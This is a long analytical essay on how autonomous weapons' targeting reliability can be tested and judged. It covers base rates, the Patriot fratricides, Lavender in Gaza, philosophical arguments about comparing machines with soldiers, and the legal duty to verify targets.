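The trials also have to be independent. Consecutive video frames look almost the same, so 30,000 frames from ten flights do not count as 30,000 independent trials. If the weapon performs either well or badly throughout each flight, the testers have only ten trials, and the upper bound on the error rate per flight is about 26%.

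A buyer does not need to see 30,000 Harpies launched before buying one, because engineers can read the rule the weapon uses to match signals. They therefore have reasons to trust it beyond its test record, and they can concentrate their tests on the parts they are unsure about. When the criterion is inside a trained network and nobody can read it, they have to rely much more on the test record.

### When fighters are rare

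A single error rate can also combine two different errors, missing a fighter and flagging a civilian. In a town of 20 fighters and 980 civilians, a system that detects 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians would flag 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. About half of the people it flags would be civilians, even though it would classify about 98% of the town correctly.

The same system gives very different results in towns with more or fewer fighters:

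| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 91% |

A test can easily hide this. If the test team films 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, the system flags 950 fighters and 20 civilians, so 98% of the people it flags are fighters. A commander who expects the same percentage in the second town will be badly wrong.

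For civilians to make up only 1% of the people flagged in the second town, the system would have to flag no more than about 1 civilian in 5,000, compared with 1 in 50 now. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would require about 15,000 scenes with civilians and no false alarms.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system identifies someone as a fighter, but it will then miss more fighters. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armies acting in good faith will let more enemies escape in order to hit fewer people by mistake. This assumption matters because testers measure error rates at one setting, and those rates change if a commander changes the setting.

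### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army encountered the problem of rare targets with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

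Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, which would look very good in a test report. But *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) points out that two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were attacks on its own side. The board noted that 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could produce a tragedy.

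People had noticed Patriot's weaknesses beforehand. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio query, but the board said this system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it properly.

Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes another warning. Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the logic for this mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, among many kinds of aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews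 not to use the automatic mode.

When Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles move too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement. Hawley says the apparent success made the army complacent. By 2003 its operators had learned to trust the software. The early studies had correctly predicted where the automatic mode would work badly, but the army still used it there 20 years later.

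A safety measure was partly responsible for the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had told units to keep their launchers on standby so that Patriot couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters told the units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. A test of the software alone would not have exposed this danger, which came from the combination of automatic mode, a new procedure and an ambiguous order.

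According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed the Tornado shoot-down on a similar mixture of causes, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the batteries' autonomous operation. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both shoot-downs, and the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*'s 2017 collision with an oil tanker, to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. The collision killed ten sailors. The navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

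Patriot had a descriptive goal. Nobody disputed afterwards that a Tornado was not a missile. The case shows that a weapon can fail badly in the field without having to make a value judgement, but it can't show whether a weapon with an evaluative goal would have done worse.

### Why trials seldom match the war

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose testers have shown that a drone's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 in every condition they could think of, and that these conditions make up 99% of its use. If it is wrong half the time in the remaining 1%, its overall error rate will be about 51 in 10,000, roughly fifty times the limit found in testing. More trials in the same conditions would not reveal this.

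A small change in conditions can make a targeting program much less accurate, as happened with an experimental US Air Force program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised in December 2021, reports a talk about the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official. The program did well at first, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

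He was more worried that the program remained about 90% confident in its answers. That 90% was the program's own estimate, though people sometimes repeat the figures as if it had scored 90% in testing and 25% in war. Defense One describes the 25% as the result of a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed. Military Times goes further and says that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". Defense One does not say how many images the test used, so the 25% cannot be treated as a precise measurement.

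Overconfidence would be especially dangerous in a weapon like Schuller's submarine hunter, which attacks when its calculated certainty is above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 90% and the program is right only a quarter of the time when it reports 92% certainty. It will attack in those cases, and three in four of the attacks will be mistakes. Testers can check whether a program is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% certainty, but this result too may hold for one sensor and not for another.

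Simpson blamed the training data and still wanted the Air Force to pursue target recognition. More varied pictures would probably have helped, but Defense One explains that armies often have plenty of overhead images and very few from other angles, and that pedestrians are much easier to photograph than Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers therefore increasingly train recognition programs on artificial pictures generated from real ones. These can supply the missing angles, but not details of the missile that nobody knows.

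The Air Force program also had a descriptive goal, because anyone who inspected the site could tell whether the object was a missile. A program that had to recognise hostile people would have the same trouble with angles and sensors. It would also have trouble when the meaning of the evidence changed, and a sharper picture would not solve that. If farmers started to carry guns, for example, a gun would become weaker evidence that someone was hostile.

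Trials also mislead because they can miss rare events. Suppose a drone always mistakes crutches for rifles, and one person in 1,000 uses crutches. If testers show the drone 1,000 people at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be on crutches. A tester who thinks of crutches can hire an actor and find the fault in an afternoon. An army needs both kinds of testing, because random trials are better for measuring how often a weapon fails and imaginative testers are better at finding out how it fails.

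Enemies can deliberately create the conditions in which a weapon fails, so a fault that would occur once in 10,000 ordinary encounters can occur every day once they discover it. Fighters might hide their rifles from a drone. They might also cause it to attack civilians, for example by hiding a radio in a market and transmitting military signals from it, if they think the deaths will help their cause. Peacetime trials can't establish an error rate for these situations, because the rate depends on what the enemy learns.

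*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 academic articles on autonomous weapons. It concludes that testing can't fully assure a weapon's reliability in the field, partly because the weapon's subsystems may interact unpredictably. It recommends that armies keep checking reliability after the weapon enters service.

Retesting a system after changes is sensible, and it has to include every change to the software. If engineers retrain the drone to recognise crutches, they change the numbers inside the network, and the drone may behave differently towards people with walking sticks, or towards people with neither. Strictly speaking, it is a new system with no test record. Engineers can rerun the old recorded scenes overnight, but those scenes become less informative with repeated use, because the engineers adjust the software until it passes them. The live trials would have to start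 again. If an army needs seven months to complete 30,000 trials and updates its drones every month, it will never finish testing the version it is flying.

### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that critics should ask whether an autonomous weapon is reliable when a particular person uses it for a particular task, rather than whether it is reliable in general. He gives the example of a rifle, which may almost never jam in a laboratory, jam occasionally in a forest, and jam often in a sandy desert. It will also jam less for a marine who keeps clearing out the sand than for someone who has never held a rifle.

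His second example, on target selection, is that some missiles home in on the strongest radio source ahead of them and can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires one into an area with both, it may destroy the civilian transmitter. Wood calls this "predictable misbehavior". The missile did what it always does, and the fault lies with the commander who used it there.

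Wood uses this argument against critics who reject all autonomous weapons as unreliable, and it succeeds. It also counts against a manufacturer who advertises a drone as 99% accurate without saying where, against whom and with which crew. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two engagements, which show how much these details matter, since its automatic mode suited fast missiles much better than skies full of aircraft.

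But the argument depends on users knowing the weapon's limits. The marine can see the sand, and the commander can read in a manual that the missile follows the strongest radio source. The officer who launches the drone towards the armed herders has no such manual, because nobody knows the drone's criterion. However competent he is, he can't tell that their village is the wrong place to use it.

Wood thinks people can learn to work with opaque systems as handlers learn to work with combat dogs. A handler can't see what a dog is thinking but learns how it behaves. The comparison seems right for a drone that flies with the same crew for months and displays its choices before it fires. It is less reassuring for a weapon that goes out alone on its first mission, when the crew has seen it work only in training. Users also don't always persist long enough to learn. According to The War Zone's *Air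 Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, at least one pilot in an earlier American trial switched off the AI assistant in his cockpit before it could help him.

Armies can avoid some of the problem by choosing an easier task. Wood gives the example of a drone that clears enemy trenches for a short time in a narrow, purely military area. He compares this with shelling the trench, which also involves no new decisions once the firing starts. Testers could learn a good deal about such a drone, because they would know roughly where and when it would be used. They would still have to check how it treats soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

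### What explanations add to tests

If the difficulty is that a machine's criteria are opaque, it would help to have one whose answers can be explained. Researchers call this explainable AI. One common technique is to colour a picture to show which parts influenced the answer.

Wood, in his article on explainable AI, thinks such explanations mainly help the people who design weapons and those who investigate their mistakes. The coloured picture might show the engineers that the drone pays attention only to rifles. That would prompt them to film armed herders before anyone launches it. This is probably the best use of explanations in testing, because they suggest which of the many untested situations to try next.

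Explanations can also mislead. Wood describes computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of a program that classified a photograph of a dog. One coloured picture showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and another showed the evidence that it was a transverse flute, but the two pictures were almost the same. They showed which parts of the photograph the program used, but not how it used them. Similarly, if a picture highlights a man's rifle, the program might be checking whether he is armed or whether he holds the rifle like a trained soldier, and it would judge the herders differently under those two criteria.

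Wood says explanations have no value once an autonomous weapon is flying without supervision, because nobody is there to read them. He also doubts that people could check the weapon's reliability by reviewing its explanations beforehand. A complete list of explanations would have to cover every angle, light level and temperature at which the weapon might encounter each object, and nobody could use it. A shorter list would leave out factors that might change the weapon's decision.

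This objection is convincing against certifying a weapon by reading its explanations, but less convincing against using them to find a reason to reject it. A lawyer could reject a drone for targeting people because they are armed without knowing what it will do at every temperature. However, the coloured pictures do not yet reliably show even whether a drone chooses targets for that reason.

Wood adds that armies may conclude from fluent explanations that anyone can operate the weapon after a little general training, when the crew needs long experience with that particular system. Soldiers may also take an explanation as a justification, particularly if they are in a hurry and the weapon has usually been right.

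### Lavender's 90%

The best-known accuracy figure for a machine that selects people comes from the war in Gaza, and it is disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system, called Lavender, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender is a decision-support system and attacks nobody itself, but the officers said the army treated its output almost as an order.

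The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. It also says that an analyst must independently examine every target. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

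According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas.

If this happened as described, the sample was large enough for its purpose. With 270 correct answers out of 300, for example, the true figure would probably be between about 87% and 93%. Because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, the 90% also reflects how rare militants are in the population, unlike many accuracy figures. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. With a 10% error rate, it would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

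But the rate may have changed, because the army reportedly moved the cutoff. "In a day without targets", one officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." A lower cutoff usually adds people against whom the evidence is weaker. Suppose the original list contained 1,000 people, of whom 900 were militants, and a lower cutoff added another 1,000, of whom 500 were militants. The accuracy of the whole list would fall from 90% to 70%, and nobody would know unless the staff drew a new sample. Wood assumes that armies will, in good faith, do the reverse.

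A bigger difficulty is that the test apparently measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. +972 Magazine describes the remaining 10% as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing, which is not the same as having no affiliation with Hamas. The officers found it unclear who counted as an operative. One asked whether the term covered someone who takes no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things". Another said that the training data had included civil defence workers, so Lavender was more likely to select civilians who communicated in similar ways. A third recalled that when the army defined operatives more broadly, Lavender started to select police officers and civil defence staff.

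The way Lavender was trained may also have made its mistakes harder to measure. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined an Israeli officer's presentation about a system that the organisation believes is Lavender or a closely related system. The system's engineers used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers train a program on examples of known militants and a large population whose status nobody has confirmed. The program then flags people who resemble the known militants. Without a set of confirmed civilians, testers can't directly measure how often it flags civilians by mistake. They can only investigate a sample of the people it flagged, as the officers say the army did.

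Lavender bears more directly on evaluative goals than Patriot or the Air Force program, because people had to decide what made someone an operative, and their decision changed. But some of the reported errors were factual, such as confusing people who had the same name or selecting someone who was using a militant's old phone. The officers' accounts do not show what share of the mistakes were of this kind. They also cannot show how an autonomous weapon would have performed, because people chose when to lower the cutoff and whether to check the results.

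### Evidence from Ukraine and from 2026

Both sides fly many drones in Ukraine, but those flights may not provide better data on target judgement. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one company's representative said this was to protect civilians. If that is how the drones are used, their success rate mainly measures how well they reach targets that people have chosen, and a test team could not use even an excellent rate to determine whether the drones could choose targets themselves.

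A March 2026 strike on an Iranian elementary school has prompted more questions about AI in targeting. Lawfare reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls, and appears to have been American. Some people speculated that Claude Gov, Anthropic's AI model for government use, was partly to blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead describes failures in the military's ageing target databases, including a missed note that the building was a school.

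The strike suggests that testers should check how a weapon handles outdated data, although it is not evidence about an autonomous weapon and the role of AI in it is unclear. A weapon might recognise buildings perfectly in 30,000 trials and then attack a school because an old database entry lists it as a barracks. Testers could plant outdated entries in the database to see whether the system detects them. However, they could not find every outdated entry already there, and a building can become a school after testing ends.

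## Comparing machine judgement with human judgement

Soldiers also act on outdated information, and nobody can inspect the criterion a soldier uses to judge a target. Armies select, train and examine their soldiers, but they don't put each one through 30,000 trials to measure how often he would shoot an innocent driver at a checkpoint. Defenders of autonomous weapons therefore argue that a machine doesn't need near-perfect judgement, only better judgement than the soldiers it would replace.

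### Arkin's standard

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of this view. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) summarises his reasons for thinking robots may one day obey the laws of war more reliably than people. He expects them to have better sensors and combine information faster. They won't be afraid or angry, and they need not share human biases. Designers can also make them take greater risks to be sure of a target. Arkin doesn't think soldiers set a high standard. He cites a US Army survey of the mental health of troops returning from Iraq, some of whom had permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture.

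His best point is probably that a robot can take more risk than a soldier before firing. A soldier at a checkpoint has to decide before a truck reaches him, because he may die if he waits. A robot standing alone in the road can let the truck come close, because if there is a bomb, the army loses only a robot. But this advantage shrinks when the weapon is protecting people, because a weapon guarding a convoy can't wait much longer than a soldier could without endangering the convoy.

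Sparrow accepts that, judged only by its consequences, a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human troops do would have a strong case in its favour. But he doubts that soldiers' actual behaviour is the right standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that his comrades kill three. Sparrow thinks it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it.

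This comparison works less well for honest mistakes. A careful soldier who shoots a civilian in the dark may have done nothing wrong. A machine can't be careful or negligent, so we have to ask whether the people who launched it took enough care. The answer depends on how much risk they are allowed to impose on civilians.

### How much risk an army may impose

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system must be given its cost, its usefulness and who suffers if it fails. A bridge might have to carry five-ton vehicles for 100 years. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is. But if it collapses after rainfall expected only once in 300 years, it may be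 nobody's fault, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources.

A single failure doesn't always show whether a system meets its tolerance level. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will make 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate, they need figures for many patients to tell whether the drug stays within that rate. Simpson and Müller think regulators could license each model of weapon in a similar way, after thorough tests. A tolerance level might allow one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. In their view, the resulting deaths would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame for them.

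The civilians could object that they never agreed to this, and that the enemy is putting them at risk to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller test whether that is unfair by comparing policies for a population of 20 million, including some policies from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
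| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that everyone else benefits. Policy G is unequal but makes no one worse off. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon resembles policy G if it removes the risk to one side's soldiers and also reduces the risk to the other side's civilians. They therefore require that enemy civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

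An all-human army is a debatable baseline. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a dam that protects a valley from floods but could itself collapse. The villagers benefit if the dam is less dangerous than the floods. But an army, unlike a flood, comes because the attacking state chooses to send it. Sparrow makes a similar point about civilians who say they would prefer robots to soldiers. They are choosing between two threats from the same attacker, so he thinks their consent is in many ways coerced.

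The baseline must also account for how often the army attacks. If a weapon kills half as many civilians per attack, but the government orders three times as many attacks because its own soldiers are safe, civilian deaths rise by 50%.

### Real soldiers and imagined machines

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare machines with an idealised person who perceives the world accurately, understands it rationally, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he intends. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, especially in combat. People are overconfident, rely on stereotypes and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

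Heller also thinks that distinction requires less insight into other minds than critics suppose. A soldier may usually attack someone in enemy uniform without knowing what that person intends, and software can learn to recognise a uniform. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller makes the opposite mistake and compares real people with an imagined machine. They trace two of his figures to companies that sell recognition software. One company claimed 94.78% accuracy for software that recognises consumer goods. Another claimed "nearly 95% certainty" in a promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure comes from a war, and even at 94.78% accuracy the software gets about one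 picture in 19 wrong.

Schwarz and Renic are right that this is poor evidence for Heller's forecast, but their objection doesn't refute the claim that armies should use machines if the machines do turn out better. They answer that claim by arguing that one can't judge warfare by technical performance alone, because its laws presuppose people who understand what it means to kill. They also warn that machines change how people decide, citing a report that an operator working with an American targeting system could approve as many as 80 targets an hour. A study that compared soldiers with machines would not measure this effect, because an operator working with a machine no longer judges as a soldier would without one.

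Heller's argument has another difficulty, which better data would not fix. When critics say that a machine must not decide to kill, he answers that it decides nothing and only carries out targeting rules that people have programmed. But then the biased people he describes are still choosing the targets. He could reply that they do so away from combat. That would help with fear and exhaustion, but less with stereotypes, which analysts may pass on to a weapon when they label its training videos. And if the goal is evaluative, the programmers and analysts may not know which features the weapon uses.

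### How often soldiers are wrong

Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether autonomous weapons would raise or lower the risk to civilians. One reason is that soldiers' error rate is hard to measure. After an air strike, the army may not find out who was in the building, or whether a dead man was a fighter. If a soldier wrongly holds fire, there may be no record of it. Lawyers may also disagree about which attacks were mistakes.

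In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) argues that critics apply a double standard, since philosophers are much more hopeful about driverless cars. He points out that nobody knows in advance whether either technology will reduce deaths. However, it is much easier to find out for cars, because police and insurers record crashes and there is rarely any dispute about whether a driver should have hit a pedestrian.

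Even accurate records could mislead if armies use soldiers and machines in different places. In this invented example, each makes 1,000 attacks:

| | Wrongful attacks by soldiers | Wrongful attacks by the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 4 of 200 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Towns | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Total | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

The weapon is worse than soldiers in both places. It seems much safer overall only because the army mostly uses it where mistakes are rare.

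Researchers could make the comparison fairer by showing soldiers and software the same recorded scenes. But soldiers in a laboratory aren't afraid or exhausted, and Arkin and Heller think fear and exhaustion cause many of soldiers' mistakes. Soldiers watching a recording also can't shout a warning or ask a colleague who knows the area. The test could therefore make soldiers look better or worse than they are in war.

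### One mistake in every copy

Two forces with the same error rate can have very different patterns of error. Suppose an army enters 100 villages at the same moment, and in each village a man comes out of his house carrying a farm tool that the army has never seen before. If each village has its own patrol, and each patrol independently has a 1% chance of mistaking the tool for a weapon, the army will kill one man on average, with only about a 0.3% chance of killing five or more.

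Now suppose that 100 copies of one robot enter the villages instead, and there is a 1% chance that their software mistakes this kind of tool for a weapon. The army will again kill one man on average. But there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 100 men do.

Human errors are not fully independent either. A whole battalion may hear the same false rumour or share the same prejudice. But soldiers differ, and some may hesitate or refuse. Human Rights Watch (2012) considers compassion an important check on the killing of civilians, and warns that a dictator with robots would not have to fear his troops turning on him. Heller replies that compassion is irrelevant to legal compliance and that anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good. He may be right about the average soldier, but a few soldiers who object to an order are enough to alert everyone else, and a force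 of identical machines would not include those few objectors.

Identical software has an advantage too, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. If the robots entered the villages one after another, the army could stop after the first death and save the other 99 men, but it could do nothing if they all entered at once. The danger depends on how many copies act before anyone notices a mistake. Armies could also buy software from several manufacturers to make the weapons less likely to fail together, but then they would have to test each version.

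### Questions, training and punishment

After a wrongful shooting, an investigator can ask the soldier why he fired. He may say that the man he shot had reached into his coat, which the investigator can check with witnesses, but he may also lie or misremember. If a machine fired and the army has kept its software and sensor data, investigators can replay the scene without the coat and see whether the machine still fires. They can repeat this test many times, which they can't do with a soldier. However, a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so its data may be lost unless it transmitted them beforehand.

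An instructor can tell a soldier that herders in one valley carry rifles, and the soldier will usually realise that shepherds in the next valley may carry them too. A weapon retrained to account for the herders may not generalise to the shepherds.

Punishment is harder to replace. In an earlier article, Sparrow asked whom a court should try if an autonomous weapon bombed soldiers who were surrendering. He argued that the designers and the commander could not control the machine's decisions, and that nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. The children whom Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted in Uganda were not fully responsible for their killings, but Kony and his adult lieutenants were, because they armed and led the children. By the same reasoning, people who send a machine to kill remain responsible for what it does.

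Kony is an easy case because he wanted unjust killings. A commander who uses a licensed weapon within its stated limits is more like a driver who obeys the weight limit on a bridge, and Simpson and Müller would not blame the commander for a rare failure. They suggest that a law holding someone liable for every wrongful death, even without moral fault, might save lives by encouraging people to take more care. But their system depends on stated limits, which are hard to set for a weapon with a hidden criterion.

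The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it, since they will sometimes make mistakes. Blaming a robot might be a useful way to correct it, but it would probably not satisfy a family who want somebody to answer for their son's death.

### Killing for the right reasons

All these comparisons concern mistakes and their consequences. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that nobody can codify moral judgement. They also raise an objection that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

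Purves and colleagues begin with the traditional principle that a state must go to war with the right intention. A government that repels an invasion only as an excuse to seize its neighbour's oil fields acts wrongly, even though it has a just cause. They think each soldier who kills must also have the right intention. They point out that a person's reasons can change what kind of act he performs. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful.

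Purves and colleagues then imagine a sociopath who joins an army that is defending its country. He likes following orders, so he attacks only lawful targets and never uses disproportionate force. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and never sees their suffering as a reason not to. They say that anyone troubled by the idea of sending this man to war should also be troubled by autonomous weapons, which can't act for moral reasons.

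The argument might also rule out driverless cars, which can't act for moral reasons either but may have to choose whom to hit in a crash. Purves and colleagues answer that cars exist to transport people safely and will rarely have to make such choices, whereas weapons will make lethal choices routinely. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a similar distinction in an article by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He says that the designers of any weapon intend it to do harm. Purves and colleagues add that they would not be very worried if their argument did rule out driverless cars, because any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard.

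Dombrovszki replies that killing combatants is legitimate in war, so only accidental killings of civilians should count against the weapon, and that in this respect it differs only slightly from a car. This misses the point of the example, since the sociopath kills only lawful targets. Dombrovszki's better reply is that soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough if their commander has the right reasons.

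Older weapons support this reply. Heller mentions the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew can drop it after a sonar contact, and it then attacks any submarine it finds within range. If the weapon itself had to act for the right reasons, navies would have been wrong to use this torpedo for some sixty years. It seems more sensible to ask about the crew's reason, which is that they are attacking an enemy submarine.

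The officer who launches the drone over the valley can't give a reason of this kind for killing a particular herder. He can say only that he wanted to kill hostile people and that the software classified this man as one. The argument about right reasons is weak against a weapon with a descriptive goal, because the commander knows what makes something a target. With an evaluative goal, there may be nobody who knows why this man was a target, so the argument is more plausible.

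Even then, Purves and colleagues don't think the objection is always decisive. Heller quotes their concession that it might be outweighed if the weapons reduced civilian casualties in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. They also consider a landmine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would select its victims, and it would do so without the right reasons, but they accept that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement.

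### A weapon that halves civilian deaths

Should an army use a weapon that harms half as many civilians as soldiers would on the same missions, if nobody can say which civilians it will harm or why? In a district of 10,000 civilians, for example, soldiers would kill 20 and the weapon would kill 10.

The weapon meets Arkin's standard because it does better than soldiers. Heller goes further, arguing that if an autonomous weapon would minimise civilian casualties, the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require a state to use it. On both views, it would be useful to know why the ten died, but the army need not find out before using the weapon.

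Sparrow would concede that halving the deaths is a strong argument for the weapon, but would still doubt that doing better than soldiers is enough. Schwarz and Renic would ask how anyone knew that deaths would halve, and would deny that this settled the matter even if it were true. Purves and colleagues would weigh the ten lives saved against the weapon's lack of reasons. They don't say how large a reduction is enough, and this one is much smaller than the fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Robbins, who wants people to keep control over the reasons for such decisions, would object if the weapon chose its victims by an evaluative label such as "hostile".

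Simpson and Müller's answer depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose soldiers' mistakes give every civilian a 1 in 500 chance of dying. If the weapon's mistakes are also spread evenly, everyone's chance falls to 1 in 1,000, which meets their first condition. But the weapon's mistakes might kill only armed herders. If there are 100 of them, each has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, fifty times the risk from soldiers, while everyone else is safe. This distribution resembles policy F, which Simpson and Müller reject.

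As long as nobody knows about this pattern, a herder might reasonably estimate his own risk at 1 in 1,000 and prefer the weapon. He would change his mind if he learned how the weapon worked. It would be hard to justify the weapon to him on the grounds that nobody had told him, especially if the army could have discovered the pattern.

Under Simpson and Müller's other condition, the risk must be as low as technology allows, so the army has a duty to try to reduce it. Investigators could start by looking for a pattern among the people the weapon has already killed. If they were all herders with rifles, the army could keep the weapon away from grazing land, which might save most of the next ten people it would otherwise kill.

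## The legal duty to verify each target

People who use a weapon must do what they can to check that each target is lawful before they attack it, so even a weapon that halved civilian deaths could put its users in breach of the law. With an autonomous weapon, the commander picks a category of target, such as enemy radars, and the weapon later picks the individual radar, so the commander does not know at launch which one to check.

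### What Article 57 requires

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must take every feasible step to check that its targets are lawful, and are not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. At the conference that negotiated the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought this duty could realistically bind only senior commanders. Sari reports that most states now read it more widely. The British military manual, for example, extends responsibility to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

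An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military. Delegates rejected this as unrealistic and settled on requiring what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. The duty therefore concerns the attacker's effort, not the result. A commander who checks carefully but is fooled by a good decoy may have complied. Firing on a guess breaches the duty, even if the shot hits an enemy tank. The officer whose drone spared the armed herders because it happened to recognise fighting units may be closer to the commander who guesses than to the one who checks.

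States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain expect reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. A weapon that fires at a 60% match might meet the Norwegian standard, but probably not the French and Spanish one. Sari thinks no fixed threshold makes sense, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the risk from a mistake. But software like the submarine hunter's needs a cutoff, or a formula for calculating one, before launch.

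The duty also concerns the particular person or object under attack. A commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still verify that the vehicle on his screen is a launcher and not a lorry. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept the bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls as a defence. In another case, its appeal judges held that the kind of zone in which attacks took place did not make them lawful. A commander therefore can't satisfy the duty by declaring a district hostile and sending a weapon to attack whatever it finds there.

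### Selection as narrowing

Sari argues that militaries select targets by gradually narrowing a large pool of candidates, though people often speak of it as a single choice. Even before the legal review, political leaders limit the kinds of target the armed forces may consider, and analysts discard candidates they know too little about or that matter little to the enemy. Review, approval and the crew's final identification then remove more candidates.

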